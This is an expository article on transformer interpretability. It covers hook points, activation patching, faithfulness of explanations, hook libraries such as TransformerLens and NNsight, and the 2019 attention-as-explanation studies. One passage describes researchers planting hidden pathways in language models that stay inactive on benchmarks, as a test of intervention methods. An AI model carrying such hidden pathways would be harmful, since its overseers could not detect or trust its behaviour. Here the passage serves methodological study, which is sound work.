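# Interpretable-by-Design Models and Hooks: Whether Exposed Attention and Activations Explain the Computation

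## What a hook records and what an explanation must show

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. To produce these scores, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These are determined by the input and the network's weights rather than chosen by a person, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

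Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model's activations lead to its output. Some study trained models with outside tools, and others build models with parts designed to be readable. Both need access to the activations, and they usually get it with a hook, which is a function that a programmer attaches to a named point in the network to read, record or replace the value passing through while the model runs.

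Recording a model's computation is easier than explaining it. A full trace of one run, with every attention pattern and activation, contains the whole computation, but someone could study it and still not know why the model wrote "Rome" instead of "Paris".

### One token through a transformer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the stock prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The model computes this prediction from the vector at the last token, "in", so that is the token to follow.

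That vector begins as a row of the embedding matrix, a lookup table with one row for each vocabulary entry. From there on it is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer contains an attention block and then a feed-forward block. Both read from the stream and add their results back to it.

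The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations. A head multiplies the residual vector at "in" by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "in" by two other matrices, which yields a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is that position's score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then outputs

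$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the (normalised) residual vector at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it, $W_V$ produces the value, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues emphasise, the formula has two separable halves: the weights $a_{ij}$ fix where information comes from, and $W_V W_O$ fixes what the head moves. In the Colosseum prompt, some head might carry information about the landmark forward to the position of "in".

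The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. The outputs of that function are the neuron activations. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the block adds to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each vocabulary token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

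Because every part contributes by addition, the logit for "Rome" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues call this decomposition direct logit attribution. It is useful, but it holds only if one treats the scaling factor in the final normalisation step as a constant, and it leaves out each part's indirect effects through changes to the input of later layers.

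Hooks can sit at any of these stages. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for the software library TransformerLens, explains that a hook point is a module that returns its input unchanged until someone attaches a function to it. Layer numbering starts at zero, so `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` holds the queries of the first layer. `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` holds each head's weighted mix of values in the sixth layer, and `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` holds the residual stream after that layer. `ln_final.hook_normalized` holds the vector that goes into the unembedding. If an attached function returns an array of the same shape, that array replaces the original value in all later computation, but if it returns nothing, the value stays the same.

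### Large weights on small values

The attention pattern is the part of a trace most easily mistaken for an explanation of which tokens mattered. A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. For simplicity, let the values be single numbers, 0.01 for A and 1.0 for B. Then A contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the head's output, and B contributes 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. B has a ninth of A's attention weight but contributes about eleven times as much, which is over 90 percent of the total.

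Real models also behave this way. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in masked words, and measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the weighted value vectors. They confirmed earlier reports that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but found that these tokens contributed little because their value vectors were short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the short vectors largely cancelled the large weights. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors.

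Multiplying weight by value length repairs the arithmetic of a single head, but it does not measure an effect on the answer. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may ignore the direction in which a head writes. (Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights can explain predictions at all.)

A hook records a neuron's activation exactly, but that number may have no single meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them write their outputs to it. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so single units respond to unrelated things. Researchers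 call such units polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic, though it also finds clearly interpretable neurons alongside polysemantic ones in the same layer. The residual stream's coordinates are even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding matrices to match and get a model with identical behaviour, so nothing in the architecture makes individual coordinates natural units to interpret.

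### Carrying hooks and being interpretable by design

A programmer can add hooks to any finished transformer without changing its weights, so their presence is no evidence that the values they record mean anything to a person. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of architectures built for readability, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a criterion they call causal necessity. A model is interpretable by design (their word is "intrinsic") if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

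A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's recorded activations. It fails this test because changing its prediction does not change the model's output. A concept bottleneck passes because one network $g$ turns the input into scores for named concepts, and a second network $f$ computes the answer from those scores alone, so that $y = f(g(x))$. Changing the score for "has wings" therefore changes the input to $f$.

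However, the test depends heavily on what "interpretable" means. Every neuron in an ordinary GPT-2 also lies on the computation path, and overwriting one will usually change the output at least slightly. But the ordinary neuron lacks an interpretation, and showing that it affects the output doesn't provide one. So the test can rule out an explanation that lies off the path, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

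It also gives little evidence of how much of the computation runs through the readable part. Strict bottlenecks tend to lose accuracy because the predefined concepts leave out information the task needs. Hybrid versions therefore add a side channel $z$ of unlabelled numbers, so the output is $y = f(c, z)$, where $c$ is the concept scores. Gao and colleagues still count these as intrinsic designs but acknowledge that they trade some structural fidelity for capability. Editing a concept in such a model may well change the output even when most of the information behind the answer passes through $z$. CB-LLM, a language model of this type, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, which shows that its designers saw this leakage as a real danger.

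The survey sorts existing designs under five principles, and some designs fall under more than one:

- Functional transparency: build the model from operations whose mathematical form a person can inspect, such as a sum of separate curves, one for each input feature.
- Concept alignment: tie internal variables to concepts for which people already have names.
- Representational decomposability: keep different factors of meaning in separate parts of the internal vectors, so that someone can edit one and leave the rest alone.
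- Explicit modularization: divide the computation among distinct modules, with a router that selects which of them process each input.
- Latent sparsity induction: train an otherwise standard network so that most connections or activations are zero, in the expectation that compact sub-networks will form.

All of these approaches have drawbacks, usually less expressive power, a need for extra supervision, or harder training, and most have so far been tested only at small or moderate scale. Gao and colleagues also warn that a sparse feature can still be polysemantic.

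### Faithful, plausible and how to tell

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave an earlier, more general version of this warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be how the model reached it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

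Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and they make better decisions, although none of the highlights accurately describes what the model did. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly also fails, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

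They treat built-in interpretability as a claim that needs proof, and think models that advertise it should face the same tests as explanations produced afterwards. They also expect every explanation to be wrong on some inputs, since any explanation short enough to be useful drops information, so they want faithfulness measured in degrees. How to measure it remains unsettled. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts can vary with the task and the model.

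Anyone who offers a recorded value as an explanation must show that it is the value the model computed, that the output depends on it, and that the description people have given it holds on new inputs.

A hook's recording can be wrong if the model was rewritten before the hook was attached. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common simplification that folds the learned scaling of a normalisation step into the matrix that follows it. This preserves the model's output but changes the value between the two steps, so a hook placed there records a value that the original model never produced. Libraries differ in how far they rewrite a model this way before they attach hooks.

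### Testing whether the output depends on a value

Researchers can test whether an output depends on a value by changing the value and rerunning the model. The crudest change is zero ablation, in which a hook function overwrites a value, such as one head's output, with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary choice inside a network, and if a head's output normally stays near a large constant, replacing it with zeros severely disrupts the model. Mean ablation instead overwrites the value with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes what varies between inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation.

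Both methods remove everything at once. The activations at the end of "The Colosseum is in" also encode that the text is English and that a place name should come next, so if an ablation ruins the answer, the experimenter can't tell which missing information was responsible. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and substitutes the saved value at one chosen point. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that point carries information about the landmark. What the experiment can detect depends on the second prompt. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model stores the language of the text. The experiment can't detect parts that behave identically on both prompts, even if they are essential to the answer.

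Experimenters usually score the result by the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Probabilities can mislead because, as Heimersheim and Nanda calculate, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

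Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions support different claims. Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer "Rome". Copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far apart the results can lie with a toy circuit in which parts A and B feed a part C:

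| Circuit | Clean value of A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted value of A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Answer stays wrong: A is not sufficient | Answer breaks: A is necessary |
| C = A OR B | Answer returns: A is sufficient | Answer survives: A is not necessary |

A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would miss A in one of the circuits. The OR case occurs in practice, since heads that normally do little sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables an important head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the ablation showed less than a third of the original head's contribution.

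A component can also be sufficient to restore an output without doing all the computation that produces it. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean value into a run on random words restores "Prize", so the neuron alone is sufficient. But that value already reflects the work of the head and both word embeddings in the clean run. The experiment has found a point that the whole computation passes through, and tests of necessity reveal the rest of the circuit.

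All of these interventions also put the model in states that it might never enter by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives the patched point $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, although both coordinates came from real runs. They also tested three popular intervention methods on language models, and all three produced activations measurably unlike natural ones. The difference can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that no natural input uses and still produce the answer that the experimenter hoped for.

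To test how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can turn on when an intervention produces unusual activations. Switching them off afterwards shows which successes depended on them. On a pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations, the obvious warning sign, did worse than chance at identifying these spurious successes.

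The results from unmodified models are more reassuring, but only partly. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units working outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task relied on such units under one method, an optimised search that Liu and Chen deliberately prevented from using the direction that carries the genuine signal. Their check is also unreliable when every unit stays within its usual range but their combination is unusual. Success with plain patching in a small model therefore seems to be decent evidence of dependence, while success found by optimisation deserves more suspicion.

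### Descriptions and new inputs

Even if the recording is right and the output depends on the value, any description of what the value means is still a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats validating that description as a separate step, after taking the network apart and describing the pieces. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Patching alone does not meet this standard, because its results always concern the family of prompts that the experimenter chose.

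Suppose a researcher labels the neuron that promotes "Prize" a detector of the phrase "Nobel Peace". A fair test would specify in advance which unseen texts should activate it and which should not. These texts would include other sentences about the prize, "Nobel" followed by "Physics", a history of peace treaties, and plenty of text unrelated to either word. A polysemantic neuron could match its label on every sentence about prizes and still fire just as strongly on computer code. The label would then be wrong, although the ablation result would still hold because "Prize" would still depend on the neuron in the original prompt.

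## Hook libraries: whether the recording matches the model

Most researchers load a model through a library that attaches the hooks for them. If the library replaces parts of the model, the recorded values may differ from the ones the original model computed.

### How the libraries reach an activation

Anthropic built an early tool of this kind, Garçon, for models too large to run on one computer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in a companion piece to their mathematical framework for transformers. Garçon runs a model on a server and lists named "probe points", such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. A researcher writes a short Python function and attaches it to one of these points. During a forward pass (one run of the model from input to logits), the function receives the value at that point, which it can replace, and a "save context" where it can store data.

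Garçon saves only the data a function selects, because a large model's full set of activations is enormous. A function can also condense the data on the server. For example, a researcher can run millions of texts through the model and keep a running list of the ten that activate each neuron most. Elhage and colleagues estimate that sending every activation back to the user would make this search orders of magnitude slower.

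After leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability, Neel Nanda found nothing comparable to Garçon outside the company. He wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library whose core features closely follow Garçon's. Its original design, `HookedTransformer`, rebuilds every supported model in one common architecture with hook points at fixed names. `run_with_cache` returns the logits and the recorded activations, and `run_with_hooks` attaches functions for a single run and then removes them. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a short function zeroes the values of one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The model's loss on a sentence, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453.

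A common architecture let researchers write an analysis once and run it on any supported model. But the developers had to rebuild each new architecture by hand, and any difference from the standard open implementation in Hugging Face's `transformers` library was a possible bug. TransformerLens 3 therefore loads models through `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the Hugging Face code and maps its parts onto uniform hook points. The older `HookedTransformer` still works, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

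The attention block is a partial exception. The bridge's basic wrapper, documented on TransformerLens' *attention module* page, passes the input to Hugging Face's own attention code and places one hook before it and one after, so the hooks can't reach the scores and patterns inside. For Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the bridge reimplements attention step by step, according to TransformerLens' *position_embeddings_attention module* page. For GPT-2, which produces queries, keys and values with a single matrix, the bridge splits the matrix into three and redoes the rest of the attention calculation itself, as the source code in TransformerLens' *joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) shows. So even in the new version, an attention pattern from GPT-2 or Llama comes from TransformerLens code running on the original weights.

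NNsight works on the original code of any model written in PyTorch, the standard programming framework for neural networks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that a researcher writes ordinary PyTorch expressions inside a `trace` block. NNsight first collects these expressions into an "intervention graph", then runs the model with the extra operations inserted, keeping only the intermediate values the researcher has marked for saving. In one example, setting three neurons of Llama-3-8B to 5 makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie". Adding `remote=True` sends the same graph to NDIF, a service that hosts large open models and returns only the saved values.

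The drawback of using the original code is that each model family names its modules differently. In NNsight, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that standardizes these names, so `model.layers_output[5]` retrieves the same kind of value from more than 50 model variants. The Hugging Face code still runs unchanged.

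KempnerForge, a training framework from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, includes tools for capturing activations. Its `ActivationStore`, documented on the Kempner Institute's *kempnerforge.model.hooks* page, attaches hooks to modules by name and moves the captured values out of GPU memory. Another function runs a whole dataset through the model and collects the activations so they can be saved to a file. The hooks record a module's output, so one attached to `layers.0.attention` returns the attention block's output vector for each token, not the attention pattern.

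### Rounding and fast attention

Two programs can implement the same formula but return different numbers, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A transformer performs billions of such operations. Dumas considers this numerical mismatch one of the drawbacks of rebuilding models in a common architecture.

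A hook may be unable to record attention patterns even when nobody has rebuilt the model. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the attention scores of one head form a grid of about a million numbers. The straightforward "eager" code computes and stores the whole grid, applies the softmax and multiplies the result by the values. Faster kernels (programs that run on the GPU) such as FlashAttention process the grid in small blocks. For each query, they keep a running sum of the exponentiated scores and a running weighted sum of the value vectors, then divide the weighted sum by the sum of exponentiated scores. This produces the head's output without ever storing the finished attention pattern in memory, so a hook cannot read it.

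A researcher has to run the slower eager attention code to see an attention pattern, so TransformerLens forces the bridge to use it, and nnterp switches to it when a user asks for attention probabilities. The recorded pattern therefore comes from code that the deployed model would not normally run. The TransformerLens developers report a difference of about 0.001 between eager attention and Hugging Face's default in 32-bit arithmetic.

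This drift is harmless for most experiments. In the demo notebook's patching example, the logit difference is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so even if all of the drift affected that measurement, it would be only about 1/7,000 of the gap between the two.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding errors. A router scores several feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model runs only the highest-scoring ones for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one runs, and that changes the later computation. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports a test of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in 16-bit arithmetic. The logit errors relative to the original implementation had a standard deviation of about 0.002. These errors are small on average, but the trace for an individual token might still show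 an expert that the original model did not use for it.

Numerical precision can also cause a mismatch. The bridge loads models in 32-bit arithmetic by default, while companies often serve them in 16-bit formats to save memory. The recording is then more precise than the deployed computation, so the two don't match exactly.

### Rewritten weights

`HookedTransformer` deliberately changes a model's internal values, in addition to the small, accidental changes caused by rounding errors. When it loads a model, it rewrites the weights by default to make the activations easier to analyse.

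The folding of layer normalisation is the clearest case. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by the root mean square of what remains. Call the result $\hat{x}$. The model then multiplies $\hat{x}$ by a learned scale $w$, adds a learned bias $b$ and passes the sum to a matrix $W$ with its own bias $c$. Folding uses the identity

$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + c = \hat{x}\,(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W) + (bW + c)$$

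where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side never computes the scaled vector.

Suppose $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$, $w = (2, 0.5)$, there are no biases, and the matrix has the single column $(3, 4)$. The original model scales $\hat{x}$ to $(2, -0.5)$ and then computes 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The rewritten model has the column $(6, 2)$ and computes 1 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 4. The outputs agree, but a hook just before the matrix records $(2, -0.5)$ in the original model and $(1, -1)$ in the rewritten one.

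The reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes three more rewrites that the loader applies by default:

| Rewrite | What changes inside | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fold layer normalisation into the next matrix | The vector that enters the matrix | Same logits |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | The average of each residual vector becomes zero | Same logits |
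| Centre the unembedding matrix | Nothing before the logits | All logits at a position shift by the same amount, and the probabilities stay the same |
| Fold each head's value bias into the attention block's output bias | Each head's values and output lose a constant | Same logits |

Centring the residual stream is safe when layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, but it would not be safe in Llama, whose simpler normalisation skips that subtraction. Centring the unembedding does not change logit differences, so patching scores based on them are unaffected.

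Folding the value biases can change the result of an experiment. Because attention weights sum to 1, a head's value bias adds the same constant to its output on every input, and folding moves that constant into a bias shared by the whole block. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant in the original model but not in the rewritten one, so zero ablation gives different results even though the two models behave identically without intervention. Mean ablation avoids the problem because both models keep the constant, the original in the head's average output and the rewritten one in the shared bias.

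*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) compares a new hook library with existing ones in a benchmark that reproduces the introductory task from each library's documentation. The benchmark could not exactly reproduce TransformerLens's caching because TransformerLens modifies the model.

The bridge instead keeps the raw weights by default. Users who want the old behaviour call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which overwrites the weights in place, so they have to reload the model to get the original values back. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* page recommends this mode for direct logit attribution. Each component's contribution has to be multiplied by the final normalisation's learned scale before it reaches the unembedding matrix, and the folded matrix already includes that scale. Multiplying a raw contribution by the raw matrix omits the scale and gives the wrong attribution.

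A rewritten model can be better to analyse, but its internal values belong to an equivalent network rather than the original. Researchers who report results about those values should state which rewrites they applied. The description "GPT-2 small, loaded with TransformerLens" is not enough, because the rewrites depend on the library's version and on the loading call.

### An attention pattern that no hook recorded

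Mamba-2 is a language model whose layers carry a state forward from token to token instead of using attention heads. At each step, part of the state decays and new information enters. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows that the same computation can be written in an attention-like form. TransformerLens uses this equivalence to offer an "effective attention" matrix for Mamba-2, citing *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) for the idea.

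According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *ssm2_mixer module*, the library calculates this matrix after the run has finished:

$$M = L \odot (C B^\top)$$

Here $C$ and $B$ correspond roughly to queries and keys, and $L$ holds the decay between each pair of positions. The function reconstructs the matrix from hook recordings of $B$, $C$ and the step sizes, together with decay parameters from the weights. Hugging Face's Mamba-2 code doesn't use the reconstructed matrix, so a researcher can't test it by overwriting it and watching the output.

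By default the matrix isn't even a complete reconstruction. It leaves out a factor $\Delta_j$, the step size at position $j$, which controls how strongly that token enters the state. Only with the option `include_dt_scaling=True` does the matrix satisfy

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, x_j + D\, x_i$$

where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$, $y_i$ is the output of the state computation, and $D$ is a learned weight on the current token. Suppose two earlier tokens both have an entry of 0.5 in the default matrix, with step sizes of 0.1 and 1.0. They look equally important, but their true weights are 0.05 and 0.5, a tenfold difference. The default may still be useful for comparing Mamba-2 with a transformer. It can't show how much each token contributed.

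### Errors that raise no warning

Many mistakes with hooks produce plausible numbers. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's `transformers`, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return an array of activations instead of a tuple (a fixed-length Python list) containing that array. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Older code used `output[0]` to take the array out of the tuple. If the output is already the array, `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch instead. If a researcher ran 32 prompts at once, the code could continue with activations from only one of them, without raising an error.

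Standard hook names can also be ambiguous. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens's `hook_mlp_in` normally reads the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and models built like BERT, which normalise at a different place, it reads the stream after attention. TransformerLens's *TransformerBridge Model Structure* page describes `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the output of the attention block. These are different vectors with the same shape, so checking dimensions can't distinguish them.

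A trace and a generated answer can start from different tokens even when the user typed the same prompt. When `run_with_cache` receives text, TransformerLens by default prepends a beginning-of-sequence token, even for models that were not trained with one. It does this because attention heads often attend to the first position when they are inactive, and information about a real word there is lost. But the bridge's `generate` function does not use this setting and gives the model tokens in its native format, according to TransformerLens' *bridge module* page.

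A hook left over from an earlier experiment is another hazard. Hooks stay attached until removed, and if a hook function crashes partway through a run, the clean-up may never happen. The next run, meant to be unmodified, would then include the old intervention.

To catch some of these errors, nnterp runs four tests whenever it loads a model:

- The outputs of each module have the expected shapes.
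- The attention probabilities sum to 1 (if the user has enabled them).
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality.

These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it appeared. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle errors in the attention hooks or in identifying modules. For example, a library might return layer 4's attention pattern under layer 5's name. The tests could miss this error in GPT-2 small because both patterns have the same shape and sum to 1, and editing either would probably change the output. Access to attention probabilities is especially fragile because it relies on finding a particular variable inside Hugging Face's code, which a new release may rename.

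Comparing the logits with the original model's is a stronger check, though the folding example shows that it isn't enough. TransformerLens's developers test several variants of each model, including one with the old hook names but raw weights, to separate errors in the computation from effects of the rewriting. A researcher who needs an exact recording is safest comparing internal values directly. Both versions should run the same tokens with raw weights in the same precision, and the residual stream should match after every layer.

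### The size of a full trace

Completeness has a price in storage. An attention pattern has one weight for each pair of positions, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. The residual stream grows only in proportion to the length. In bytes, the two sizes are

$$\text{patterns} = \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{tokens}^2 \times \text{bytes per number}$$

$$\text{residual stream} = \text{layers} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

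if one saves the stream once per layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its stream is 768 numbers wide. For the 33-token sentence in the TransformerLens demo, all the patterns together take about 0.6 MB at 4 bytes per number. For 1,024 tokens they take 604 MB, while the residual stream takes 38 MB.

For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the attention patterns for one text of 32,768 tokens take about 2.2 TB at 2 bytes per number. If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, storing it once per layer takes 8.6 GB, which is 256 times less. About half of each attention pattern is zeros, because tokens can't attend to later ones, but the rest still takes about 1.1 TB.

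Nobody routinely saves traces of that size, so the libraries help users record less. TransformerLens can filter hook points by name and stop the run after a chosen layer. For the demo's first-layer patterns, this gave exactly the same values as the full recording. Garçon reduces the recording further by computing summaries on the server, but users have to choose those summaries in advance. If a later question requires data they discarded, they have to rerun the model with the same weights, code and input.

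### Closed models

Rerunning a model requires access to it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that commercial interfaces to closed models gave researchers neither activations nor gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in an internal value would change the output. TransformerLens now lists more than 9,000 supported models, all of them open. An outside researcher can't attach a hook to a model whose weights a company keeps private, unless the company runs the hook for them.

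Garçon gives a company's own staff this access, even to models spread over many GPUs. NDIF could give it to outsiders without releasing the weights, because a researcher sends an intervention graph and gets back only the values they asked to save. Its designers consider the architecture suitable for commercial use, but a company that adopted it would have to show that the model behind the hooks runs the same weights and code as the one its customers use, because outsiders would have no original to compare it with.

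## Attention weights as explanations of predictions

Even an exact recording of an attention pattern shows only the proportions in which one head mixed information from different tokens. Yet people often shade each word of an input by its attention weight and present the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

In 2019 three groups of researchers tested this practice on text classifiers built on recurrent networks. Transformers have since largely replaced these networks, so the numerical results are now only of historical interest. Most of the researchers' objections also apply to transformers, and there are new objections specific to transformers.

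### Different weights, same prediction

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running state as it goes. The 2019 classifiers mostly used a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is

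$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with attention on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital notes, question-answering data and sentence pairs. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

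They compared how attention ranks words with the rankings from two other measures of importance. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures how much the prediction changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. Across seven classification datasets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Leave-one-out gave similar results.

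Weak agreement proves little by itself, because neither measure is a ground truth. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to random, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged both problems and partly answered the second by showing that gradients and leave-one-out, which the same noise should have affected, generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Attention and gradients also agreed much better in a simpler model that computes each word's vector without using its neighbours, with τ between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same seven datasets.

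For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained model's attention weights and kept its word vectors fixed. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. On many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On a large share of texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

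One of their examples is a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight "was", but in both cases the model gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the BiLSTM encodes the review's negative sentiment in every word vector, so that every score $s_t$ is about −4.6. Any weights that sum to 1 then give a total of about −4.6, and $\sigma(-4.6)$ is about 0.01. When the scores differ, the prediction stays the same as long as the weights sum to 1 and give the same weighted average of the scores. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so its weights can vary in 177 independent ways under these two constraints.

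Predictions did depend on the weights in one of the hospital tasks, deciding from a discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shifting the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in those notes are enough to identify the disease. For the other tasks, their experiment suggests that the prediction does not depend on that particular set of weights, given the word vectors. It doesn't show that the highlighted words were unimportant, since "waste" may have influenced every vector in the review.

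### Erasing the attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible answers per task. Some models had attention over words, others over words and then over sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the classification step.

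Erasing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random item did. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. So attention weights carry some information about importance. But in most cases, erasing the highest-weighted item did not change the model's decision, even in models whose last attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer.

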